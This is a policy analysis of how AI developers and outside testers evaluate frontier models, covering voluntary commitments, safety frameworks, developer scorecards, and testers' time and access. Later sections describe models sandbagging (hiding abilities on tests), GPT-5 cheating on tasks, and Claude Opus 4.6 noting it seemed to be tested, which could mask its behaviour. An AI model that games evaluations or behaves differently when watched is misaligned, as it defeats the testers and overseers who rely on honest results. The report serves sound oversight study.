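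### The White House commitments

The Biden administration brokered the first collective promise, a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that it announced on 21 July 2023. A second group of companies signed in September.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, two of which concern testing directly. Companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, with attention to five areas:

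- biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems;
- whether a model can copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias.

They also promised to publish a report with each significant new model. The report would include the safety tests they had run and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, but they could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

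Outside testing was the most demanding commitment for the companies. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that most of them already did internal red-teaming, but that they had never all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. The text of the commitments does not specify who the experts would be, what they would see or for how long. An Associated Press story, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments also left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

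The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could have released an untested model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without breaking the commitments. No clause covers what a company should do if a test goes badly.

The officials involved saw the commitments as temporary. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed the process, called them "a bridge to where we need to go". The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. This resembles Barnes's plan, but there is no public evidence that the White House was following a plan from Barnes or anyone else. It had hurried because the technology was moving fast.

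The text does show some of the advocates' influence. The government's list of concerns in July 2023 included self-replication, an odd item beside chemical weapons and bias. ARC had tested GPT-4 for this a few months earlier, and the clause probably descends from that test. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, Anthropic wrote that it had supported including red-teaming in the commitments. It had also lobbied for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops measurement standards, so that the agency could play a larger part in testing AI.

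The companies had also promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing and sharing ways to test models and reduce their risks. Joining it did not oblige a company to test any particular model. A writer on Malware News was concerned that Inflection and Amazon, which had signed the White House commitments, were not members.

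### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, tied test results to decisions, which the White House commitments had not done. It was the first safety framework of its kind, and Anthropic (2023) modelled it on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The policy put Claude 2 at AI Safety Level 2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine.

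A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded in half of its attempts at tasks designed to show early signs of self-replication. Anthropic would then have to protect the model against theft by criminals and could release it only after expert red-teaming had found no meaningful risk of catastrophe. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. For models at the current level, it promised to publish model cards describing their abilities, limitations and test results.

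ARC Evals (now METR) had helped to design the self-replication tasks, and Anthropic credited it with "originating and spearheading" the approach. ARC Evals published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic did. It said it had been consulting several parties and wanted each developer to state which test results would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needed and how it would catch warning signs early. It also wanted developers to be ready to pause and to let outsiders verify that they were keeping their promises.

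METR openly called the policies a "testbed" for broader norms and rules based on testing, which it said should eventually include industry standards, outside audits, and national and international regulation. It hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. A month later it edited the post, after readers worried that it was offering company policies as a substitute for laws.

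METR's and Anthropic's documents were written in close cooperation but differed on whether rivals' dangerous models could justify a developer's own. METR suggested that a developer could keep scaling an unsafe model if its rivals' progress was even more dangerous and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to admit openly that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy included a footnote intended to prevent a race to the bottom. When the company judged how much risk a model added, it would not count other companies' models as part of the background, so another developer's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. However, Karnofsky later wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

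OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and discussed pausing, but they committed themselves to different degrees:

| Developer | How it graded danger | What followed from a high grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels | A set of safeguards for each level it had defined; pause or delay if they were not ready |
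| OpenAI | Low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories | No release above medium and no further development above high, counting the effect of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | A menu of safeguards, from which the company would choose case by case |

Amodei overstated the industry's response when he told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Google DeepMind took eight months.

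### Bletchley and the safety institutes

By then the British government had taken up the idea. It was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Michelle Donelan, the technology minister, discussed "responsible capability scaling" in a speech beforehand, and the topic went on the summit's programme. The government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Anthropic said in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it would "like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies". OpenAI used its reply to describe a framework it was still writing.

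The main result for testing was an agreement by four major developers to open their systems to testing before release. This went further than the White House commitments because the outside testers would include a government, which could hire specialists and see classified information about weapons. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's new institute the access they had agreed to.

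Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force the government had set up earlier in 2023. The United States announced its own institute, inside NIST, during the week of the Bletchley summit. Both could build tests and examine models, but neither could block a release or force a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements were more formal than a summit pledge but still voluntary.

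Through the institutes, governments began asking to test companies' models. Until then, outside testers had been small non-profits or experts whom the company had picked. A company can ignore a non-profit's request with little consequence, but refusing a government that might soon regulate it is awkward.

### Seoul

The UK and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and more had joined by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the signatories. They include the well-known American developers, as well as Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

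The signers promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. "In the extreme", they would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. Each of the sixteen companies also promised to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in France. Less than a year earlier, only one company had such a policy.

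The text is weaker on outside scrutiny. Companies should consider results from independent testers and governments "as appropriate", and should explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". They can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

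Set side by side, the agreements cover the five parts of the norm very unevenly:

| | Test | Publish results | Let outsiders test | Enough time and access | Results affect release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Not specified | No |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Yes | Yes, in model cards | In part | Not specified | Yes |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, by governments | Access promised, no minimum time | No |
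| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | "As appropriate" | Not specified | Yes, at thresholds the company sets |
| US institute's agreements, August 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, by a government | Access promised, no public minimum time | No |

None of them says how long an outside tester should have.

### Design or convergence?

The evidence that advocates deliberately designed the norm is strongest for its content. They described the sequence from company standards to laws before any company had a safety framework, and the first company to adopt one then thanked them by name. In September 2023 METR wrote about "autonomous replication and adaptation", its term for a model's ability to copy itself, gain resources and adjust to new problems. The same phrase appears in what governments agreed at the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI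 risks* (2024). Officials are unlikely to have chosen those words independently.

Other supporters had the same sequence in mind. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary action is not enough but should make effective regulation easier, and *RSPs are pauses done right* presents company policies as a step towards a policy regime that could prevent an existential catastrophe. The people involved were a small circle who advised, funded and employed each other, and two of them married each other. They didn't necessarily control the outcome, though. Barnes's team had considered writing a standard and certifying companies against it, but the companies ended up writing the standards themselves.

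Companies' desire for better products explains the early and ordinary tests better than advocacy does. The White House text lists "building successful products" as a reason for red-teaming, and most of the signers were already doing it. That desire explains less well why a company would test whether a model can rent its own server, since customers are unlikely to ask about that, or why it would promise not to sell its best model, since the promise doesn't improve its products.

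Concern for reputation explains well why such a wide range of developers signed at Seoul. Several had no prominent safety advocates inside them, so they resemble the states that adopted women's suffrage late and without much domestic pressure. Signing was easy, and not signing would have looked careless. This fits with the design explanation, because Karnofsky was counting on embarrassment and peer pressure from the start.

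Fear of liability has the least direct evidence. It would explain why companies like to name outside testers and keep long records, as Hobbhahn suggested, but it fits poorly with published thresholds. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would hesitate to announce exactly which results should stop a release, since a plaintiff could later quote the document in court.

The threat of regulation is a much better explanation, particularly for the timing. OpenAI first described its framework when the British government asked for one, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Dubach makes a related objection to Anthropic's account of its own influence, arguing that rival companies could have adopted similar frameworks in response to the same regulatory pressure. Both explanations can be true, because governments gave the companies a deadline and Anthropic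 and METR had already written something they could copy.

A less flattering explanation is that the leading developers promoted testing so that they could shape the rules. Akash Wasil, who criticised responsible scaling policies in 2023, reported that some people thought the policies were a deliberate attempt to dilute the policy debate. Wasil was not convinced, but thought it reasonable to be suspicious when companies that were scaling up their models told governments to let them continue and trust them to work out the details. Anthropic has said that it hoped its policy would inform laws. Self-interest would explain why the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, call for outside testing only "as appropriate" and do not address time. It does not explain as well why Anthropic bound itself to pause when no competitor had done so.

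Without the work of Barnes, Karnofsky and their colleagues, developers would probably still have tested their models for bias, abuse and easy jailbreaks, and governments would probably still have asked for some promises after ChatGPT. It is much less likely that sixteen companies would have agreed by May 2024 to specify when they would refuse to release a model.

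## How many developers test their models and report the results?

The answer depends on which companies researchers count. The sixteen companies that eventually signed the White House commitments include OpenAI and Google, which build frontier models, and Adobe and Palantir, which mostly build software that uses AI. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers never signed. Other researchers have graded the companies that published a safety framework, or those near the top of a ranking of models.

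### Sixteen companies that promised the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the signers could show that they had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

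The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. Most companies had less to show for testing than for the commitments as a whole:

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Its own staff red-team its models | 7 |
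| It reports its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk the White House listed | 2 |

Every company describes what its model can do, because customers want to know. The five that reported safety evaluations were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI covered the full list of risks.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The gap is wider for red-teaming alone, where the July group earned 12 of a possible 21 points and the September group 5 of 24. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the two-month head start can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments required. That seems right, because most of the July signers were building large general-purpose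 models and several of the September signers were not. Inflection is the exception among the July signers, with no points for red-teaming.

If the early signers scored well because they were already testing, the commitments may have recorded an existing practice more than they spread it. Nobody scored the same companies before they signed, so the scores can't show which companies changed anything because they signed.

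### What a score for disclosure misses

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have tested its models thoroughly and still scored zero for red-teaming because it didn't disclose the tests. Some of the zeros do seem to reflect unreported testing. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming but not for internal red-teaming, and a company that brings in outside red-teamers would probably also do some red-teaming of its own.

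The scores can also be too generous. Half of the companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum on safety practices, since they belonged to a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. Each indicator is scored yes or no, so a short red-teaming exercise can earn the same point as one that lasts months.

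Companies' own accounts of their compliance are even less reliable. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, as evidence that it had kept its promise on outside reporting. The company did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit for it.

They took their scoring method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford first published in October 2023. That index has 100 indicators and covers far more than safety, including the data and computing power used to build a model and how people use it. A developer can therefore score badly on it and still report its safety tests in detail, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 when it withheld almost everything about training. Wang and colleagues compared this index with others like it, noted that nearly all find large differences between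 companies, and concluded that the industry had no clear norms for being open with the public.

### What twelve safety frameworks commit companies to

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are easier to check because they are public. Only twelve companies had published one when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks.

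The group works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage risk. It scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For example, a framework should state how much risk the company will accept, give measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit, and name who decides what happens next.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so a shortage of ideas is only part of the problem. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where matching the best practices would have earned 75% but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Governance is also what AI companies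 could most easily copy from banks or airlines, because it requires no new science.

No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and many wrote in their frameworks only that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development. An outsider would struggle to predict from such a policy how the company would respond to a bad test result, or to show afterwards that it had broken the policy.

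These scores are low against a demanding standard. The other industries had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a field this young. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the standard they used. They scored what each document promised, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of the testing it should, and a company might do more than its framework requires. But the framework is where a developer commits to letting test results affect a release, and on this evidence most developers have committed to very little.

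### Nine developers in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies, but all of them build advanced models of their own. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose nine developers, mainly from a public ranking of models, and gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It also surveyed all nine companies, and five responded. Seven independent experts then graded the companies on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

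Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1: the Chinese developers Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), the American company xAI (0.65), and France's Mistral (0.33). Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

The overall grade is a poor measure of testing because it also reflects things like military contracts and whistleblower policies. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey. A developer can therefore lose marks partly for disagreeing with the people who run the index. The separate grade for risk assessment is more useful here. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and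 the other four an F. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute had to assume that the companies' reports were true.

The evidence behind those letter grades is more informative than the grades themselves. The Future of Life Institute reviewed each developer's own documents and survey answers for one flagship model, looking for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automating AI research, deceiving or working against the model's developers, and manipulating people.

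| Developer and model | Safety document | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | System card | All five areas | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | System card | All but manipulation | Five, including the American and British government institutes |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card, plus a report on an earlier model | All five areas | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
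| Meta, Muse Spark | Safety report | All but manipulation | Eight, including Apollo Research and SecureBio |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Model card | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception and manipulation | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Technical report | None | None; the company said it had commissioned no outside tests |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None cited | None | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None cited | None | None |
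| Mistral, Large 3 | None cited | None | None |

The first four developers published test results and said what they meant under their own frameworks. Meta, for instance, found that Muse Spark without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released the model only after adding protections it judged sufficient. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it. xAI falls between these four and the rest. It published scores for Grok 4.1, including worse results than before for deception and manipulation, but assigned the model no risk level, so readers can't tell whether any score would have stopped the release.

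Z.ai did run one test that appears in other companies' safety reports. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve finding flaws in real software. Z.ai presented the score as an achievement, whereas Anthropic used the same benchmark to help judge how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 might be. When Z.ai reported the score, it did not say what it would do if the score were too high.

All of these models date from June 2026 or earlier, and several developers have released stronger ones since. The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, kept reporting their tests. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and amended it two days later to credit the Center for AI Safety, an outside non-profit, for its part in a virology test. It published another card with the 5.1 versions in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later.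 Within a week, OpenAI revised it to add, among other things, that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July and that SpaceXAI, the new name for the maker of Grok, released Grok 4.5, so the table describes an earlier model for each of those two companies. The index does not cover Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

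### Does it matter that the missing developers are mostly Chinese?

Testing is hard to describe as a Western norm. Three of the four developers with no dangerous-capability results are Chinese, but Mistral, which finished last, is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules anywhere.

Chinese companies also work under different expectations. The Future of Life Institute suggests that they make fewer voluntary promises partly because they follow the state's binding rules, draft rules and official guidance. That would explain why a Chinese developer publishes no safety framework of its own. It explains the lack of test results less well, because no binding national rule in China yet covers the risks in the table.

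The three Chinese developers also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the survey and said it had commissioned no outside testing, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply. The experts gave Alibaba some credit for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

### When a developer can't take a model back

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have all released open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the models' parameters and run them on their own computers. This changes what testing before release has to achieve.

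A company that runs its own model can correct mistakes after launch. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five forbidden biology questions. If someone succeeds, OpenAI can change the model or its filters, and the fix reaches every user at once. The company can also withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic could do this because people used the model through its service.

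None of this works for a model that thousands of people have already copied. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. The developer also loses the controls an API provides, such as filtering requests and cutting off customers.

The model's refusals are also easy to remove. A person with the weights can fine-tune the model on forbidden answers until it stops refusing. A high refusal rate before release is therefore weak evidence of how an open model will behave after a determined user has modified it. Testing a helpful-only version is more useful, and ideally the developer also tests one it has deliberately tried to make more dangerous. If either version could give real help with a weapon, the only reliable safeguard is not to publish the weights. Letting results affect the release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer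 cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

Outsiders can learn more about an openly released model than about most closed ones, because any university or non-profit can examine it for as long as it likes without asking the developer for access or for permission to publish. But they can start only once everyone else has the model too, so their findings come too late to prevent the release.

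A second defence is that open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, so they add little danger. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies. This argument is fair while the gap is large, but it gets weaker as open models reach the abilities that led closed developers to add safeguards, because a slightly weaker model with no working safeguards may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. A developer can't know whether its model has reached that point without running the tests.

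Outsiders have begun to test models and publish results that developers have not. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in a new comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Several of the developers who publish the least about dangerous capabilities release open-weight models, which are the hardest to recall, and their models may also be among the worst behaved.

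### For which developers is testing a norm?

These scorecards record what companies do and disclose, not what developers expect of each other. In Bicchieri's account, a norm consists of those expectations, so the scorecards are only indirect evidence of whether one exists.

It is reasonable to infer that a norm exists among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They have published results with successive flagship models, and they test for nearly the same dangers, including some of little interest to customers, such as a model deliberately hiding its abilities from its testers. Each company has good reason to expect that the other two will publish results with their next model, and that people will notice if they don't. Meta has more recently started to do the same. However, California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with new frontier models, so a system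 card from 2026 is weaker evidence of a norm than one from 2023.

Even among these four, the norm is stronger for some tests than for others. In a human uplift trial, researchers give people a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. This shows much more directly than an exam whether the model would help someone cause harm, but it is slow and expensive. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, perhaps because it had already assessed a more capable model. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial in its system cards since GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine developers had run such a trial on the flagship model in the table, and that none had reported hiring independent experts to check its internal safety tests.

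xAI has some of the practice without much sign of the norm. It published test results for Grok 4.1, but named no outside testers and, for the first time since the index began, did not answer the survey.

For the others, the evidence points against a norm. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu.ai) both promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, but neither had done so sixteen months after that deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not among the sixteen signers at Seoul, had no framework either. Any of the four may test its models in private, but a norm depends on companies seeing one another comply, and rivals can find almost no evidence that these four test for dangerous capabilities.

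## What can outside testers learn in the time and access they get?

By mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all named outside testers in the safety documents they published with their flagship models. Readers can learn little from the names alone, because one organisation may have had the finished model for a month while another had an early snapshot for three days.

### Days, and occasionally weeks

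Developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had with a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists cases in which someone disclosed it. A blogger compiled the list with research by Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and asks readers to check the original sources. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. The others come from the list, which quotes system cards and testers' reports.

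| Model | Release | Tester | Time the tester had |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
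| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

(The UK AI Security Institute is the current name of Britain's AI Safety Institute.)

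The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Every test in the table was shorter, and most lasted no more than half that time.

A tester with four weeks can design tests for the particular model, find the faults in those tests and run them again. With only three days, a tester mostly has to run the tests it already has, and it can't do much more than report any odd results that appear on the second day.

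### Is the time getting shorter?

The figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks that November. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days in February 2026, but that comparison covers only three models. Some figures also count days of access, while others count days of work. The list includes only models with a disclosed testing time, so it may not be typical of the industry.

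The best-known claim that testing time has fallen comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI used to allow months for safety testing and now gave just days, according to a summary in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and the change affected both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which also drew on the story, quotes a current tester as saying that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". Asked about the report the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, a policy document that doesn't establish how much time testers had.

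The news story is probably right that some testers had only days, but "months to days" overstates the change for outside organisations. Its baseline was the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4, which included OpenAI's own safety research. OpenAI has not disclosed how long each outside expert had with that model. METR had less than a week with o1-preview seven months before the story appeared, and two or three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released five days after the story. The long testing periods on record were mostly for red-teamers, such as those who worked on GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its release in May 2024.

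Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, supports the Financial Times' earlier account. Some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said they shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap, so a week of access could allow much less than a week of testing.

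An outside tester can also lose all access. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of testing before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with any of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after an earlier model misbehaved in one. That may be why it left the institute out, but the pause wouldn't obviously rule out other kinds of tests.

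Some evidence, mostly from testers' own accounts, suggests a decline since late 2025. The shortfall against the European benchmark is better established.

### Four weeks with GPT-5

METR's test of GPT-5 is the best case on record, so it shows roughly what outside testers can learn when a developer cooperates.

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 business days after METR first got access, although METR put the length of its evaluation at three weeks.

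METR tested GPT-5's abilities to judge whether it, or slightly more capable models, could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. A model might deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score could be falsely reassuring. METR therefore had another AI system search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about things that could make the results misleading.

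According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also revealed many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident in its measurements. METR called the exercise "a big step forward". Beth Barnes, by then METR's chief executive, told Transformer for its article *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

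METR had no independent way to see how OpenAI had trained the model, so the checklist was only as reliable as the company's answers. OpenAI also had just six days, including a weekend, between METR's preliminary results and the launch, compared with three days for o1-preview. If METR had found something serious on 1 August, OpenAI would have had to fix it within six days or postpone a product that many people were waiting for.

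The public can get the results later than the developer does. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's report on the model to 7 August. Such a report can still improve the next test, but it comes too late to inform anyone's view of the release.

### Which version do they test?

Even with enough time, a tester can end up testing a different version of the model from the one released. METR had seven days with an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5, and the British institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later had the institute confirm that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model, a sensible precaution that takes little time.

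The problem is harder with safeguards, because developers often change them until the last moment. In April 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for cyberattacks and found a flaw. OpenAI said it had dealt with the flaw, and that in its own red-teaming the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test that version, and the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

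That is somewhat too strong, since the institute's work had already led OpenAI to make a change. Still, an outsider found the fault and only the developer checked the repair. The obvious remedy is for the developer to stop changing the safeguards a few days before launch so the outsider can test them again, but a company in a hurry doesn't want to wait those few days.

### Why METR said its tests were not audits

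METR described its 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It rejected the term "audit", which people sometimes used for this work.

One reason was that METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Another was that nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform the decision to release the model. It had also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. An auditor of company accounts, by contrast, can demand the records and must give an opinion to people other than the managers. METR's priority was to work out how to test models well, so that governments or other organisations could use its methods whether or not METR became an auditor.

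Access has improved since then, but METR's legal position has changed less. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. It also answered METR's questions about risk. METR's report then needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff.

METR (2026) wrote that this review was informally understood to cover only confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. It defended the arrangement, arguing that companies will share more if they can stop their secrets from leaking. But it also wrote that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information.

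Under the sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, a tester's findings are confidential if they come from a model, or a snapshot of one, that the public can't yet use. Before the launch, when a warning could still affect the release, the tester needs OpenAI's written approval to publish them. After the launch, it can publish results from the released version without permission. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has used these terms to suppress a warning, but if it had, the tester would not be free to reveal it.

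Outside testers' reliance on companies for continued access is a bigger worry than payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment for this work, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies open their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this dependence led to short testing periods and limited connections. A tester can ask for more time but has little to bargain with if the company refuses.

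### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Anthropic gave it an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February.

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour. But the model frequently wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well only because it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, it asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model.

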